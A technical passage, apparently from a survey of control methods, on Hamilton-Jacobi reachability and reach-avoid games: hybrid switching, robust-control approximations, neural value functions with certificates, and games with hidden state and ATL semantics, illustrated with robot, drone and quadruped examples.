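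The same equation covers some other requirements. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in which the agent must either reach a target by the deadline T or be in a chosen terminal set at T, while avoiding failure until then. Only the equation's condition at time T changes. If the terminal set contains all safe states, the agent must get home safely or still be safe at T. This is the "home or safe forever" requirement, which ATL cannot express, with a deadline added. The terminal set can also be the winning region of a later task, so a designer can solve a sequence of tasks from last to first.

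### Adding modes and jumps

Borquez and colleagues extend the method to hybrid systems by computing one value function V_i for each mode i. Inside the domain of a mode, the agent may stay or make a *controlled* switch to another mode. At the edge of the domain, it must make a *forced* switch. If R_ij(x) is the state after a switch from mode i to mode j, the update inside the domain is

V_i(x) = min{ min over j of V_j(R_ij(x)), max{ l, min{ g, V_i(next) } } }.

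The first term is the value after the best available switch, and the second is the value of staying. Outside the domain, V_i(x) is the smallest V_k(R_ik(x)) over the switches available there. If the environment chooses among the forced switches, V_i(x) is the largest of these values instead. The result is a *hybrid reach-avoid tube*, which contains every combination of mode and continuous state from which the agent can force a return by the deadline without failing first.

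If the environment can switch modes at any moment, and not only at the edge of a domain, the update needs a further maximum over the environment's possible switches. The switching term also lies outside the maximum with l, so a reset that moves the system out of the failure set can give a negative value to a state that is already a failure. This makes no difference if switches leave the continuous state unchanged and both modes have the same failure set. Otherwise, a designer who wants every failure to count should apply the maximum with l last, including in forced switches.

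The braking vehicle example shows how much the outcome depends on who controls a switch. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s on a road that can be dry (δ = 0) or wet (δ = 0.5).

| Possible switch | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None, on a dry road | 2 m |
| None, on a wet road | 4 m |
| From dry to wet, whenever the environment chooses | 4 m, even while the road is still dry |
| From wet to dry, immediately, by spreading sand | 2 m |
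| From wet to dry, half a second after the agent starts to spread sand | about 2.47 m |

The last case needs a third mode, "spreading", with a timer that starts at zero and forces a switch after half a second. During that time the vehicle travels about 0.94 metres and slows to 1.75 m/s. It then needs another 1.53 metres to stop on the dry surface. The timer adds one more continuous variable to the state.

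Such timers are important in one simulation by Borquez and colleagues, in which a spacecraft must dock with a satellite while avoiding obstacles. Once the thrusters start, they run for 60 seconds and then need 300 seconds to cool, during which the craft cannot steer. The 780-second deadline allows at most three complete burns. A planner that ignored the cooling mode could schedule a correction that the craft cannot make. In a second simulation, a jumping robot can push only while its foot is on the ground, so it must take off with a velocity that clears the next obstacle. It reaches its goal in 1.8 seconds, within the 2-second limit.

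### A quadruped on an obstacle course

Borquez and colleagues also tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The course had poles to weave between, a slope, an overhang to crawl under and a slippery section. Their model has four modes: normal walking, climbing, crawling and a faster gait for slippery ground. The continuous state consists only of the robot's two position coordinates, heading and forward speed. A separate controller moves the legs. To allow for everything the model leaves out, the disturbance may change the robot's velocity by up to 0.5 m/s.

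The grid had 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points, or 980,000 for each mode. With a horizon of 90 seconds, the computation took about seven hours on one processor. The robot then needed about a millisecond to look up its next action.

In simulation, they compared the planner with three others, running each 100 times at each disturbance level. Two of the others used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon, here 2.5 seconds. One of these also limited how quickly the robot could approach an obstacle. The third chose among 128 random variations of a plan that covered 0.4 seconds. The robot reached the goal in nearly all the runs, but in many it hit something on the way. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision, among those that reached the goal.

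| Planner | No disturbance | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reach-avoid | 100 | 99 | 81 |
| Model predictive control | 99 | 84 | 48 |
| Same, with a limit on approach speed | 100 | 90 | 44 |
| Random variations | 2 | 17 | 15 |

The reach-avoid planner was the most robust, which fits with it being the only one that had computed a response to every disturbance in the model for the whole course. It still collided in about a fifth of its runs at a disturbance level of 0.4 m/s, which was below the 0.5 m/s bound. Borquez and colleagues explain that errors in following the planned motion added to the injected disturbance, so the total could exceed the bound. The guarantee would have excluded these collisions if its assumptions had held. The collisions were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 4.8 centimetres on a grid with 10-centimetre spacing.

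The real robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials, both with a model-based leg controller and with a learned one. People pushed and dragged the robot during the trials. When someone pulled it back towards the overhang, it switched to crawling again. In one run, someone dragged it into an obstacle region, where the guarantee does not apply, and it still got out. Ten runs without a failure are encouraging, but the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 26 per cent.

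### The cost of a grid

The computing time for this method is

O(T · N² · Mⁿ / δt),

where T is the horizon, N the number of modes, M the number of grid points per dimension, n the number of continuous dimensions and δt the time step. The number of modes enters as a square because, at every grid point, each mode may have a switch to every other mode.

The exponent n is the main obstacle. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million values per mode and six need 10¹². At eight bytes each, 10¹² values would take 8 terabytes per mode, excluding working memory. The state of a drone that can move and turn freely has 12 dimensions, from its position, its orientation and their rates of change. This is why Borquez and colleagues reduced a robot with 12 joints to four variables and used only five grid points for its speed.

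Even in four dimensions, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of grid points by 16. The time step usually must also be halved to keep the computation stable, so the total work grows by a factor of about 32. The seven-hour quadruped computation would then take more than nine days. Neural networks can represent value functions in more dimensions, but showing that the learned values are correct requires separate evidence.

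### Why a grid solution is not a proof

The theorem about the sign of V holds for the exact solution of the equation. A program approximates V at grid points and interpolates between them, and the errors can favour either side.

In the braking example with δ = 0.5, suppose the grid contains speeds of 1.5 and 2 m/s. The vehicle needs 2.25 and 4 metres respectively, so interpolation gives 3.125 metres for a speed of 1.75 m/s. The true distance is 3.0625 metres, so the error is safe because interpolation overestimates the distance needed.

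Interpolating between grid points can wrongly mark losing states as winning where the agent can pass an obstacle on either side. Fisac and colleagues study a vehicle with a speed of 0.5 that must avoid a square obstacle, 0.2 wide, which moves down at a speed of 1. Directly below the obstacle is a triangular area from which the vehicle cannot escape to either side in time. The triangle narrows to a point, so near its tip it is thinner than the spacing of any grid. Grid points on either side of the tip can both be winning, and interpolation then marks the losing states between them as winning too.

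Fisac and colleagues compared their numerical solution of this example with the exact one, on grids from 51 × 51 to 301 × 301 points. The error in the boundary of the winning region averaged about a tenth of the grid spacing and was at most about half of it. This is good evidence that the method converges for this example, but it does not bound the error for another system or a coarser grid.

Jumps introduce further errors. Borquez and colleagues prevent Zeno behaviour by letting the system switch only at fixed time steps, which makes the value function approximate even without the error from the grid spacing. They also note that their algorithm may not terminate for every hybrid system, because the exact problem is undecidable.

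To turn a grid solution into a proof, an engineer needs a proven bound ε on its total error, including interpolation error. Every state with a computed value below −ε then has a true value below zero. For example, if the quadruped's designers could prove a bound of 10 centimetres, they could certify only the states computed to be more than 10 centimetres inside the winning region.

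## Robust-control approximations of the game

When an exact solution takes too much computation, an engineer can solve a simplified game instead. If every simplification favours the environment, any state from which the agent can recover in the simplified game is also recoverable in the real system. Requiring an error margin in a grid solution is one such simplification. Robust-control methods simplify the dynamics, the shapes of the sets and the agent's choice of strategy in the same way.

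### The rule that makes an approximation sound

The simplified game must not understate the environment's power or overstate the agent's. It may shrink the home set or enlarge the failure set, but not the reverse. If the agent can recover from a state in the simplified game, it can then also recover from that state in the true game, so the computed winning region lies inside the true one and is called an *inner approximation*.

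The rule also applies within the computation. Since Cpre(X) never grows when X shrinks, a program can replace the set from any round with a subset that has a simpler shape. The errors may add up over many rounds, but the computed set always stays inside the exact one.

In a one-dimensional example, the state x changes at each step to x' = x + u + d, where the agent chooses u between −1 and 1 and the environment chooses d between −0.4 and 0.4. Home is the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. To be sure of landing in [−r, r], the agent must aim for [−r + 0.4, r − 0.4], which it can reach from up to 1 unit outside. Each backward step therefore shrinks the half-width by 0.4 and then widens it by 1.

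| Disturbance bound | Home | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The last row adds 0.1 to the true bound to allow for errors in the model. This margin adds up to a loss of half a unit over five steps.

If the home interval has half-width 0.3, the first backward step produces the empty set, because shrinking the interval by 0.4 on each side leaves no points. The environment can push x + u away from zero by 0.4, so it can keep x' at least 0.4 from zero whatever u is.

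Suppose a designer underestimates the disturbance in this last system and uses a bound of 0.2. The computed region has a half-width of 1.1 after one step and grows by 0.8 with each further step, although the agent cannot force a return from any state outside home. Tests in mild conditions would not reveal the mistake, since the controller works as long as disturbances stay below 0.2. Overestimating the agent's control causes a similar error. If home has a half-width of 0.5 but a worn motor delivers only 0.4 instead of the assumed 1, the true region never grows beyond home.

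### Invariant sets with simple shapes

A set is *robust controlled invariant* if, from every state in it, the agent has an input that keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance. In the scalar example, [−0.5, 0.5] has this property because the agent can choose u = −x, which puts the next state within 0.4 of zero. No set contained in an interval shorter than 0.8 has this property.

Inside an invariant set, a controller can often pursue goals other than safety. *GUARDIAN* (2026) defines a smaller set of states from which the system stays in the safe set for one step, whatever the input u and disturbance d. If the safe set is [−3.5, 3.5], this smaller set is [−2.1, 2.1], since u and d together move x by at most 1.4.

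Invariance guarantees that the agent can stay in a set, but not that it can return after leaving. To guarantee a return, an engineer finds an invariant set inside home and computes backward steps from it. Because the starting set is invariant, each new set contains the previous one, and the agent can remain at home once it reaches the invariant set.

For a linear system x' = Ax + Bu + d, a backward step shrinks the target by the disturbance set, enlarges it by the moves the inputs can produce, and maps the result back through A. If the target is a *polytope*, a bounded set defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, shrinking it is easy. For example, if an inequality is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 5 and each component of d is at most 0.4 in absolute value, the new limit is 5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 3.8. Enlarging the polytope is harder because the list of inequalities can grow quickly from step to step.

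A *zonotope*, which is a sum of line segments around a centre, is by contrast easy to enlarge, because the program only adds segments to a list. But shrinking a zonotope does not generally give another zonotope, so the program has to choose one that fits inside the result. This leaves out some winning states but adds no losing ones.

Bansal and Tomlin (2020) report in *DeepReach* that methods with preset shapes have succeeded on high-dimensional affine systems, which are linear apart from constant terms. For nonlinear systems, these methods often rely on a linear approximation, and Bansal and Tomlin warn that the result can be far too cautious. A sound method must treat the linearisation error as additional disturbance, and even a small increase can greatly change the result. In the scalar example, a margin of 0.1 removes half a unit, but any larger margin makes the first backward step empty.

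### Tubes around a plan

Model predictive control avoids computing a whole region because it plans only from the current state. *Tube* model predictive control makes the plan robust by planning for a nominal state z, which no disturbance affects, and adding a correction that keeps the real state x close to z. The *tube* is a set that contains every possible error x − z. The planner tightens its state and input limits to leave room for the tube and the correction.

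In the scalar example, if the correction is −(x − z), the error after each step equals the latest disturbance, which is at most 0.4. The correction may need up to 0.4 of the agent's input, which leaves 0.6 for the plan. The plan must end within 0.1 of zero so that the real state ends within 0.5. Over five steps, z can start as far out as 0.1 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.1, and x can start another 0.4 further out, at 3.5. This matches the exact solution of the game.

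A poor correction can leave the planner unable to guarantee a return from any state. With −0.5(x − z), half of each error remains when the next disturbance arrives, and the error can approach 0.8. The tube is then wider than home, so the planner finds no guaranteed return, although the system has not changed.

The method needs no grid, so its practical limit is the time each optimisation takes. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) notes that model predictive control may fail to find a feasible plan when computation is limited. If the agent already has a complete plan to home, it can keep following that plan with the same correction, because the tube covers every disturbance until arrival.

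### Barrier functions and backup controllers

A *control barrier function* is a formula that defines a safe region. At every state on the region's edge, the agent must have an input that keeps the system inside despite the disturbance. While the system runs, the agent solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted input closest to the main controller's output.

For a forced return, the function must also lead home. With g and l as before (g ≤ 0 at home, l ≥ 0 in failure), a smooth function W of state and time certifies a return by the deadline if:

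- W ≥ l at all times;
- W ≥ g at the deadline;
- wherever W < 0 and W < g, the agent has an input under which W does not increase, whatever the disturbance.

This is because an agent that starts in a state where W < 0 can keep W from rising until g ≤ W. W therefore stays negative, and l is negative too, so the agent has not failed. By the deadline at the latest, g ≤ W < 0, which means the agent is home.

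W only has to be an upper bound on the true value function wherever W is negative. Finding such a W is difficult, and Bansal and Tomlin point out that it is especially hard when the inputs or disturbances are bounded.

A *backup controller* can make the search unnecessary. The engineer chooses a simple controller, such as full braking, and a small set in which it can hold the system. A state counts as winning if the backup controller brings the system from that state to this set in a fixed time, without failure, under every disturbance. The approximation is sound because it allows the agent only one of its many strategies. In the scalar example, a backup controller that uses at most 0.7 of the input gains 0.3 per step, so its region after five steps has a half-width of 2.0 instead of 3.5.

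Checking one state requires a forward simulation rather than a grid, which makes the method practical for large systems. A single run covers only one disturbance, so the engineer also needs a bound on how far any disturbance could push the system away from that run.

### Splitting the game

Bui, Monckton and Chen (2025), in *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs*, study a drone that must intercept an intruder drone before the intruder reaches a target. Their full model has 12 variables for each drone, or 24 in total. They put the limit for grid solvers at six or seven, so they reduce the model in two stages.

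They first simplify the drones. The intruder's model contains only its position, so it can change velocity instantly, which gives the environment more power than it really has. The interceptor's model contains its position and velocity, and together the two models have nine variables. The interceptor's simplification is less clearly sound, because the model lets it change acceleration instantly, while a real quadrotor must tilt first. The guarantee therefore depends on coefficients that make the modelled interceptor no more agile than the real one. The interceptor succeeded in a physics simulator with the full dynamics, which supports the choice of coefficients but does not prove it correct.

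Bui and colleagues then split the game into a horizontal part with six variables and a vertical part with three. With 30 grid points per dimension, the nine-variable game would need about 2 × 10¹³ values, while the horizontal part needs 729 million and the vertical part needs 27,000.

The interceptor might win the two parts at different times, matching the intruder's height at one moment and its horizontal position at another. The controller therefore keeps tracking the intruder after a capture in one part until it also succeeds in the other. If the horizontal gap is then at most 0.8 metres and the vertical gap at most 0.6 metres, the drones are at most 1 metre apart. Bui and colleagues prove that this method preserves the capture guarantee under certain conditions.

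Splitting a game by direction works only when the parts barely affect each other. Tasks made of successive stages are easier to divide, and for some of them the stage-by-stage solution of Hirsch and colleagues is exact.

### Finite abstraction

An engineer can also divide the continuous state space into cells and solve a finite game on them. For each cell and each of a finite number of inputs, a program finds every cell the system could reach in one step, from any point in the starting cell and under any disturbance. In the finite game, the environment chooses which of these cells comes next. It therefore controls the exact position within the starting cell as well as the disturbance, which gives it more power than it has in the original game.

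This construction must satisfy the conditions of an *alternating simulation*. For every input that the finite game allows in a cell, the agent must have a matching input at each real state in that cell. Every real outcome of the matching input must lie in a cell that the finite game lists as a possible outcome. The matching input may depend on the exact state.

A *feedback refinement relation* also requires that the same input be valid throughout the cell. If cells overlap, the game must list every cell that contains a possible outcome. The controller can then select inputs using only the current cell, so it can work with coarse sensor readings.

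Cell size can change the result of the finite game. In the scalar example, the possible next states from one cell cover an interval as wide as the cell plus 0.8. Home has width 1. With cells of width 0.5, the interval has width 1.3, which is too wide to fit in Home, so the first step is empty. With aligned cells of width 0.2 and inputs in steps of 0.2, the finite game gives the exact answer of 3.5.

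Large cells can also create false loops. Under full input towards home, x moves at least 0.6 per step, so it leaves any cell of width 1 within two steps. But some points in the cell are still in it after one step, so the cell is one of its own possible successors in the finite game. In that game, the environment can therefore keep the agent in the cell for ever.

With a finite abstraction, any finite-game solver can handle the temporal requirement, including repeated return. However, the computation required grows with the number of dimensions, as it does for a grid.

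### Learning the value function

Bansal and Tomlin replace the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training requires no solved examples. The program samples random states and times, measures the *residual* (how far the network's output is from satisfying the game's differential equation), and adjusts the network to reduce it. Training also penalises errors at the deadline, where the value is known, because otherwise a constant function could satisfy the equation. It starts at the deadline and gradually extends backwards in time. The network uses sine functions because the controller depends on the gradient of V, which common piecewise-linear networks represent poorly.

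The DeepReach paper demonstrates its method on a nine-dimensional collision problem with three vehicles and on a ten-dimensional narrow passage problem. The method allows for disturbances, but the three vehicles cooperate, so the nine-dimensional result does not show that the method can handle an opponent in that many dimensions.

In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) add an opponent to the training. Searching for both players' best moves at once is difficult, so they build two sets of simulated games. In one, the program tries many input sequences for the agent while the opponent follows the gradient of the current value function. In the other, the roles are reversed. The best score from each search becomes a training target for the network. A weak opponent makes the targets in the first set too optimistic, and a weak agent makes those in the second too pessimistic, so using both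 should reduce the bias. They tested the method on wheeled robots, drones and a humanoid.

An older approach, ISAACS, trains a controller and an opposing disturbance policy together by reinforcement learning. According to Teoh and colleagues, this joint training can be unstable or need a lot of data on complex problems. Training against an opponent improves a controller, but neither approach proves that the opponent found the worst disturbance.

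### Making errors fall on the safe side

Training that reduces only the size of the residual treats optimistic errors, which mark losing states as winning, the same as pessimistic ones. Jang and Xiao (2026) study games of avoiding failure without a disturbance in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. They prove that a function can have the right values at the deadline and satisfy the equation almost everywhere but still differ from the true value, and that its errors are then always optimistic.

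To remedy this, they train for the largest safe region subject to an inequality that, if it holds everywhere, keeps the region inside the true one. The network accepts at most six nearby obstacles. When there are more, the program merges pairs into the smallest disc that covers both, which is sound because it can only enlarge the failure set. They tested the method on a three-dimensional car and a ten-dimensional quadrotor, both without an opponent.

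*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar inequality for games with disturbances. It trains the residual to stay below zero by a margin ε. The exact solution of this shifted problem is always conservative and differs from the true value by at most ε times the remaining time. The margin also covers modelling errors of up to ε in the rate at which the value changes. In simulation, collision rates stayed roughly constant until the relative change in the vehicles' speeds reached about ε.

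One of their tests is a six-dimensional pursuit game in which a vehicle must avoid collision. The table compares three training methods. Its last column covers runs in which the vehicle starts from states known to be safe and faces a learned pursuer. Without a safety controller, 16 per cent of these runs ended in a collision.

| Training method | Unsafe states marked as safe | Sampled points that violate the inequality | Runs with a collision |
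|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 1.2% | 52% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 2.0% | 50% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0.06% | 3% | 7.8% |

ConDR makes far fewer classification errors, but the collision rate falls much less. This is probably because the controller uses the gradient of the learned function, which can be wrong even where the sign is right. A sound region therefore does not guarantee that the controller extracted from the same network will work.

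A one-sided penalty alone has a trivial solution that marks every state as unsafe. When Givens and colleagues removed the term that prevents this, the vehicle collided in 35 per cent of runs in a three-dimensional version of the game, compared with 18 per cent without any safety controller. The network classified every state as unsafe, so the safety controller was always active and steered the vehicle using a meaningless gradient.

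The tests on nine- and thirteen-dimensional systems did not include an adversary. The six-dimensional pursuit game did, but it is the three-dimensional game in different coordinates. The results are encouraging for large systems and for adversarial games separately, but not yet for large adversarial games. They also cover only avoiding failure, so forcing a return needs a separate test.

### Certificates for every state and for most states

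A *deterministic certificate* proves a statement about every state in a region. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtain one with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. They ask it for any state and time at which the residual exceeds a limit ε₂, or any state at which the error at the deadline exceeds ε₁. If none exists, the learned value differs from the true one by at most

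ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The engineer can use this bound as the error margin, as with a grid solution. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program trains the network further near that point and tries again.

The guarantee is strong, but certifying it takes a lot of computation even for a small problem. The case study has two state variables, no disturbance and a network with 16 neurons in one hidden layer. The solver took 23 minutes to certify a total error of 0.30 and 92 minutes for 0.243. At 0.219 it found a counterexample, and further training could not bring the error down to that limit. An error of 0.243 is large in this example because the function that defines the initial set has a minimum of −0.5.

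Other verifiers use mixed-integer programming, an exact search that suits piecewise-linear networks. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies it to learned safety filters, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) alternates it with a search for counterexamples. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray note that, for nonlinear systems, an earlier certificate of this kind holds only for a piecewise-linear neural model of the dynamics. The engineer must then bound the difference between that model and the real system.

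A *probabilistic certificate* limits the share of bad states instead. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray use one for a wheeled robot that discovers obstacles as it drives and must always be able to return to a safe region within 8 seconds. Their network takes a map of the obstacles and outputs the value function for the robot's position, heading and remaining time. They trained it on 250 maps that a grid solver had solved.

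To test a starting state, the program simulates the learned controller without any disturbance. It then requires clearance for the worst possible drift. If the disturbance can add a velocity of up to d and a turning rate of up to ω, a robot with top speed v drifts at most

dt + ½vωt²

after t seconds. With their values (d ≈ 0.028, ω = 0.01 and v = 1), the drift after 8 seconds is at most about 0.55 metres. A run that clears every obstacle and ends inside the safe region with this much to spare succeeds against every allowed disturbance.

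The program tests a random sample of N states in this way. If none fails and (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, then with confidence 1 − β at most a fraction ε of the region is bad. Comparing 30 candidate regions at ε = 5 per cent with an overall error probability of one in a million requires a β of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ for each region, which takes 336 samples without a failure. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray draw 7,652, which allows for some failures. They also certify a smaller fallback region in advance, with ε = 0.5 per cent.

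In 4,000 simulated runs from the fallback region, the robot missed the deadline twice and never hit an obstacle. The disturbances were random, so these runs do not test the worst case, which depends on the drift formula. The regions certified for individual maps contained about 78 per cent of the true winning region. On the finest grid, the network and certification together took 3.1 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the exact solver.

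The probability in this certificate applies to starting states drawn uniformly from the region, but a real robot may spend most of its time in a small part of it. An opponent who can influence where the robot is when it needs to return could steer it towards the bad states. A probabilistic certificate is therefore reasonable for accidental failures but weak against an intelligent attacker.

### Choosing a method

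| Method | Main assumption | Size reached | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes and zonotopes | Linear dynamics, or a bound on the linearisation error | High-dimensional affine systems | Deterministic |
| Tube model predictive control | A correction that keeps errors in a known tube | Depends on the time for each optimisation | Deterministic |
| Barrier function or backup controller | A valid function, or a controller with a bound on its drift | Needs no grid | Deterministic |
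| Splitting the game, as in Bui and colleagues | Parts that barely interact | 24 variables, simplified to 9 and split into 6 and 3 | Deterministic, apart from grid error |
| Finite abstraction | A bound on the next states from each cell | Similar to a grid | Deterministic |
| DeepReach, MADR and ConDR | A known model | 13 variables without an opponent; 6 with one for ConDR | None without further checks |
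| SMT certificate, as in Solanki and colleagues | A very small network | 2 variables in the case study | Deterministic |
| Sampled certificate, as in Muenprasitivej and Aksaray | A drift bound and random starting states | 3 variables | Probabilistic |

The deterministic entries assume that the disturbance bounds are correct and that the program accounts for its numerical errors. A backup controller is often a good starting point, because many machines already have an emergency stop or a return routine. If its region is too small, the engineer can switch to a method that lets the agent use more of its strategies.

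### Unrecoverable systems and overly cautious approximations

An inner approximation can be small or empty either because the environment really can prevent a return or because the simplifications made the environment too strong. An *outer approximation*, which reverses the soundness rule, helps to tell which. The agent has at least its true power and the environment has at most its own, so the computed region contains every true winning state.

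Suppose engineers know only that the disturbance bound in the scalar example is between 0.3 and 0.5. Five backward steps give a half-width of 3.0 if the bound is 0.5 and 4.0 if it is 0.3. The agent can therefore force a return within five steps from x = 2.8 but not from x = 4.2, and whether it can do so from x = 3.6 depends on the actual bound. A better measurement of the disturbance might settle that case, but a finer grid cannot.

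To prove that a state is losing, an explicit strategy for the environment must defeat every possible controller. The rule "push by 0.4 in the direction of x + u" does this when the home half-width is 0.3. A disturbance that defeats one controller shows only that this controller is inadequate.

When there is no opponent, one successful simulation proves that a state is winning. Jang and Xiao use this to measure how conservative their quadrotor's safe region is, by comparing it with the states from which at least one of about a thousand sampled input sequences avoids every obstacle. In a game with an opponent, a successful simulation shows only that some path leads home, which is the collaborative property.

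If these checks leave the question open, the engineer can relax one simplification at a time, such as by using smaller cells, a stronger correction or a better backup controller. If the region grows, excessive caution was at least part of the problem. If it stays empty, the system itself may need to change, and the engineer can use the calculation to work out how. For example, with a home half-width of 0.3 and a disturbance of 0.4, a stronger motor doesn't help, because each disturbance arrives after the agent has chosen its move. The agent needs a wider home set, a weaker disturbance, or shorter control steps that give each disturbance less time to act.

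## When the agent cannot see the full state

Most of the controllers described so far choose each move using the exact state, but real sensors leave part of the state hidden. A robot may be unable to tell two identical corridors apart, or may know its position only to within half a metre. Such an agent may be unable to force a return even from states that would be winning with full information. Games with hidden state are also much harder to solve.

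### Two rooms that look alike

A robot starts in one of two rooms. In the left room, action 1 leads home and action 2 leads into a pit. In the right room, the actions are swapped. With full observation, both rooms are in the winning region, and the controller is a two-line table that gives the action for each room. If the rooms look the same to the robot, it cannot use the table, and each action leads into the pit from one of the rooms. If the environment chooses the room, the robot's best strategy is to toss a coin, which gets it home with probability one half.

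The robot's *belief set*, the set of all states it may be in given what it has observed, is {left, right}. The robot could win from either state if it knew which one it was in, but no single move works in both, so the belief set is not winning. In general, an agent can carry out a strategy only if the strategy gives the same move after any two histories that look the same to it. Logicians call such a strategy *uniform*.

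If the robot also has a third action, "look", which leaves it where it is but shows which room it is in, it can get home in two steps. It looks, then takes the correct action.

Two quick checks can save a designer a harder calculation. First, full observation can only help the agent, so a state that is losing with full observation is also losing without it. Second, if the full-information controller gives the same move in all states that look alike, the agent can use it unchanged from any belief set inside the winning region. The docking robot's return strategy passes the second check because it always drives in, so it works even if the robot does not know how many cancellations its opponent has left.

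### The game over belief sets

To solve a game with hidden state, a program can convert it into a game with full observation whose states are belief sets:

1. Start with the set of all states the agent may be in at the beginning.
2. For a belief set B and an action x, collect every state that could come next, from any state in B and under any environment move.
3. Divide the collected states into groups that look alike to the agent. Each group is a possible next belief set, and the environment chooses among them.
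4. Count a belief set as home if all its states are home, and as a failure if at least one of them is.
5. Solve the new game by working backwards from home, as in any finite game.

The agent can always calculate its belief set from its past actions and observations, so nothing in the new game is hidden from it. The new game for the two rooms is small.

| Belief set | Action | Possible next belief sets |
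|---|---|---|
| {left, right} | 1 or 2 | {home}, {pit} |
| {left, right} | look | {left}, {right} |
| {left} | 1 | {home} |
| {right} | 2 | {home} |

The algorithm adds {left} and {right} in the first round and {left, right} in the second. Without "look", it stops after the first round.

A game with 20 hidden states has up to 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty belief sets, and each further state roughly doubles the number. Even crude sensors reduce it considerably, because after an observation a belief set contains only states that produce that observation. If a sensor divides the 20 states into four groups of five, each group has 31 non-empty subsets, for at most 124 belief sets in total. A program needs to construct only the belief sets that can be reached from the start of the game.

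### Recognising home

The fourth step counts the agent as home only when it is certain that it is home. This is stricter than requiring every path to pass through home. Suppose a robot without a dock sensor knows that its dock is in one of two cells of a corridor. If it drives through both cells, it passes over the dock, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home is true, but it never knows when to stop and charge.

Alur and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing a formula to give an agent a goal only if the agent can observe every proposition in it. If one agent's goal is to enable another to do something, the first must also observe everything the second can observe, because otherwise it could not tell whether it had succeeded. A designer can meet the requirement by adding a dock sensor, or by defining home as a state the robot can recognise, such as "charging current is flowing". Returning home repeatedly also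 requires the agent to recognise when it is home, since it must know that one trip has ended before it starts the next.

### How hard the problem becomes

When the agent sees the full state, deciding whether it can force a return takes time proportional to the number of transitions. Alur and colleagues show that with hidden state the problem is *EXPTIME-complete* for a single agent, which means that some algorithm solves it in exponential time and no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. The lower bound comes from John Reif's 1984 work and holds even for the single formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home, which says only that agent a can force a return to home.

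For a team of agents with different observations, no algorithm can decide every case. Alur and colleagues base this result on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici cite a proof published by Dima and Tiplea in 2011, which encodes the halting problem in a three-player game. Roughly, the difficulty is that each agent's best move depends on what its partner has seen, what the partner believes about it, and so on, so no single belief set is enough.

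If the team members share all their observations, they can act as one agent and the problem is decidable again. For example, the two robots that push a carriage around a track could exchange every sensor reading by radio. The model must then include the radio link, because the team loses its guarantee if the environment can jam it.

### Forgetting inside a formula

Maintained recoverability, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□⟨⟨a⟩⟩◇home, has one strategic quantifier inside another. The standard semantics of ATL evaluates the inner formula in each state as if the agent had only started observing in that state. Bulling and colleagues prove that discarding the earlier observations makes no difference with full observation, but it can change the result when part of the state is hidden.

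A shell game illustrates the problem. A shuffler puts a ball in one of two open shells while a guesser watches, then closes the shells, and the guesser picks one. The guesser can always win by remembering where the ball went. But once the shells are closed, the two possible states look alike to the guesser, and the standard semantics evaluates the inner formula without the guesser's earlier observations. Under this semantics, the guesser can therefore win whatever the shuffler does, yet the shuffler can take away the guesser's ability to win.

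The same happens to a robot that passes a sign at the door showing which of the two rooms it is about to enter. Repeated return holds, because its formula has only one quantifier and the robot can come home every time by remembering the sign. Maintained recoverability fails under the standard semantics, because the inner formula is evaluated as if the robot were lost as soon as it is in the room. Repeated return therefore doesn't imply maintained recoverability here, although it does with full observation.

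In the "no forgetting" semantics that Bulling and colleagues study, the truth of a formula depends on the whole history of states so far. A strategy for the inner goal can then use everything the agent has observed since the start, so the guesser can still win and the robot can still return.

An agent can still forget its own actions under this semantics, because a history lists only states. Bulling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions that lead to states that look alike, but only one of these states leads to a win. At the next step, the agent is treated as not knowing which action it took. Bulling and colleagues consider this a technical matter, since a modeller can record the last action in the state.

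One of their results needs this record. They claim that if an agent does not forget and can keep a property true forever, it still has this ability in at least one possible next state. In the example just described, the agent can ensure that it never loses by choosing the right action at the start, but after either action it doesn't know which one it took, so it can no longer ensure this. If the states record the action, the claim holds in this example, and repeated return again implies maintained recoverability.

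The repair increases the time needed for checking. Under the standard semantics, checking formulas about single agents remains EXPTIME-complete. Without forgetting, the time bound is a tower of exponentials whose height is the number of nested quantifiers. Maintained recoverability nests two quantifiers, so its general bound is doubly exponential. A designer can avoid the second exponential because both quantifiers name the same agent. The agent's belief set already contains everything useful it has learned, so the set alone determines whether the agent can force a return. The designer can therefore build the belief-set game once and compute maintained recoverability there with the usual two fixed points.

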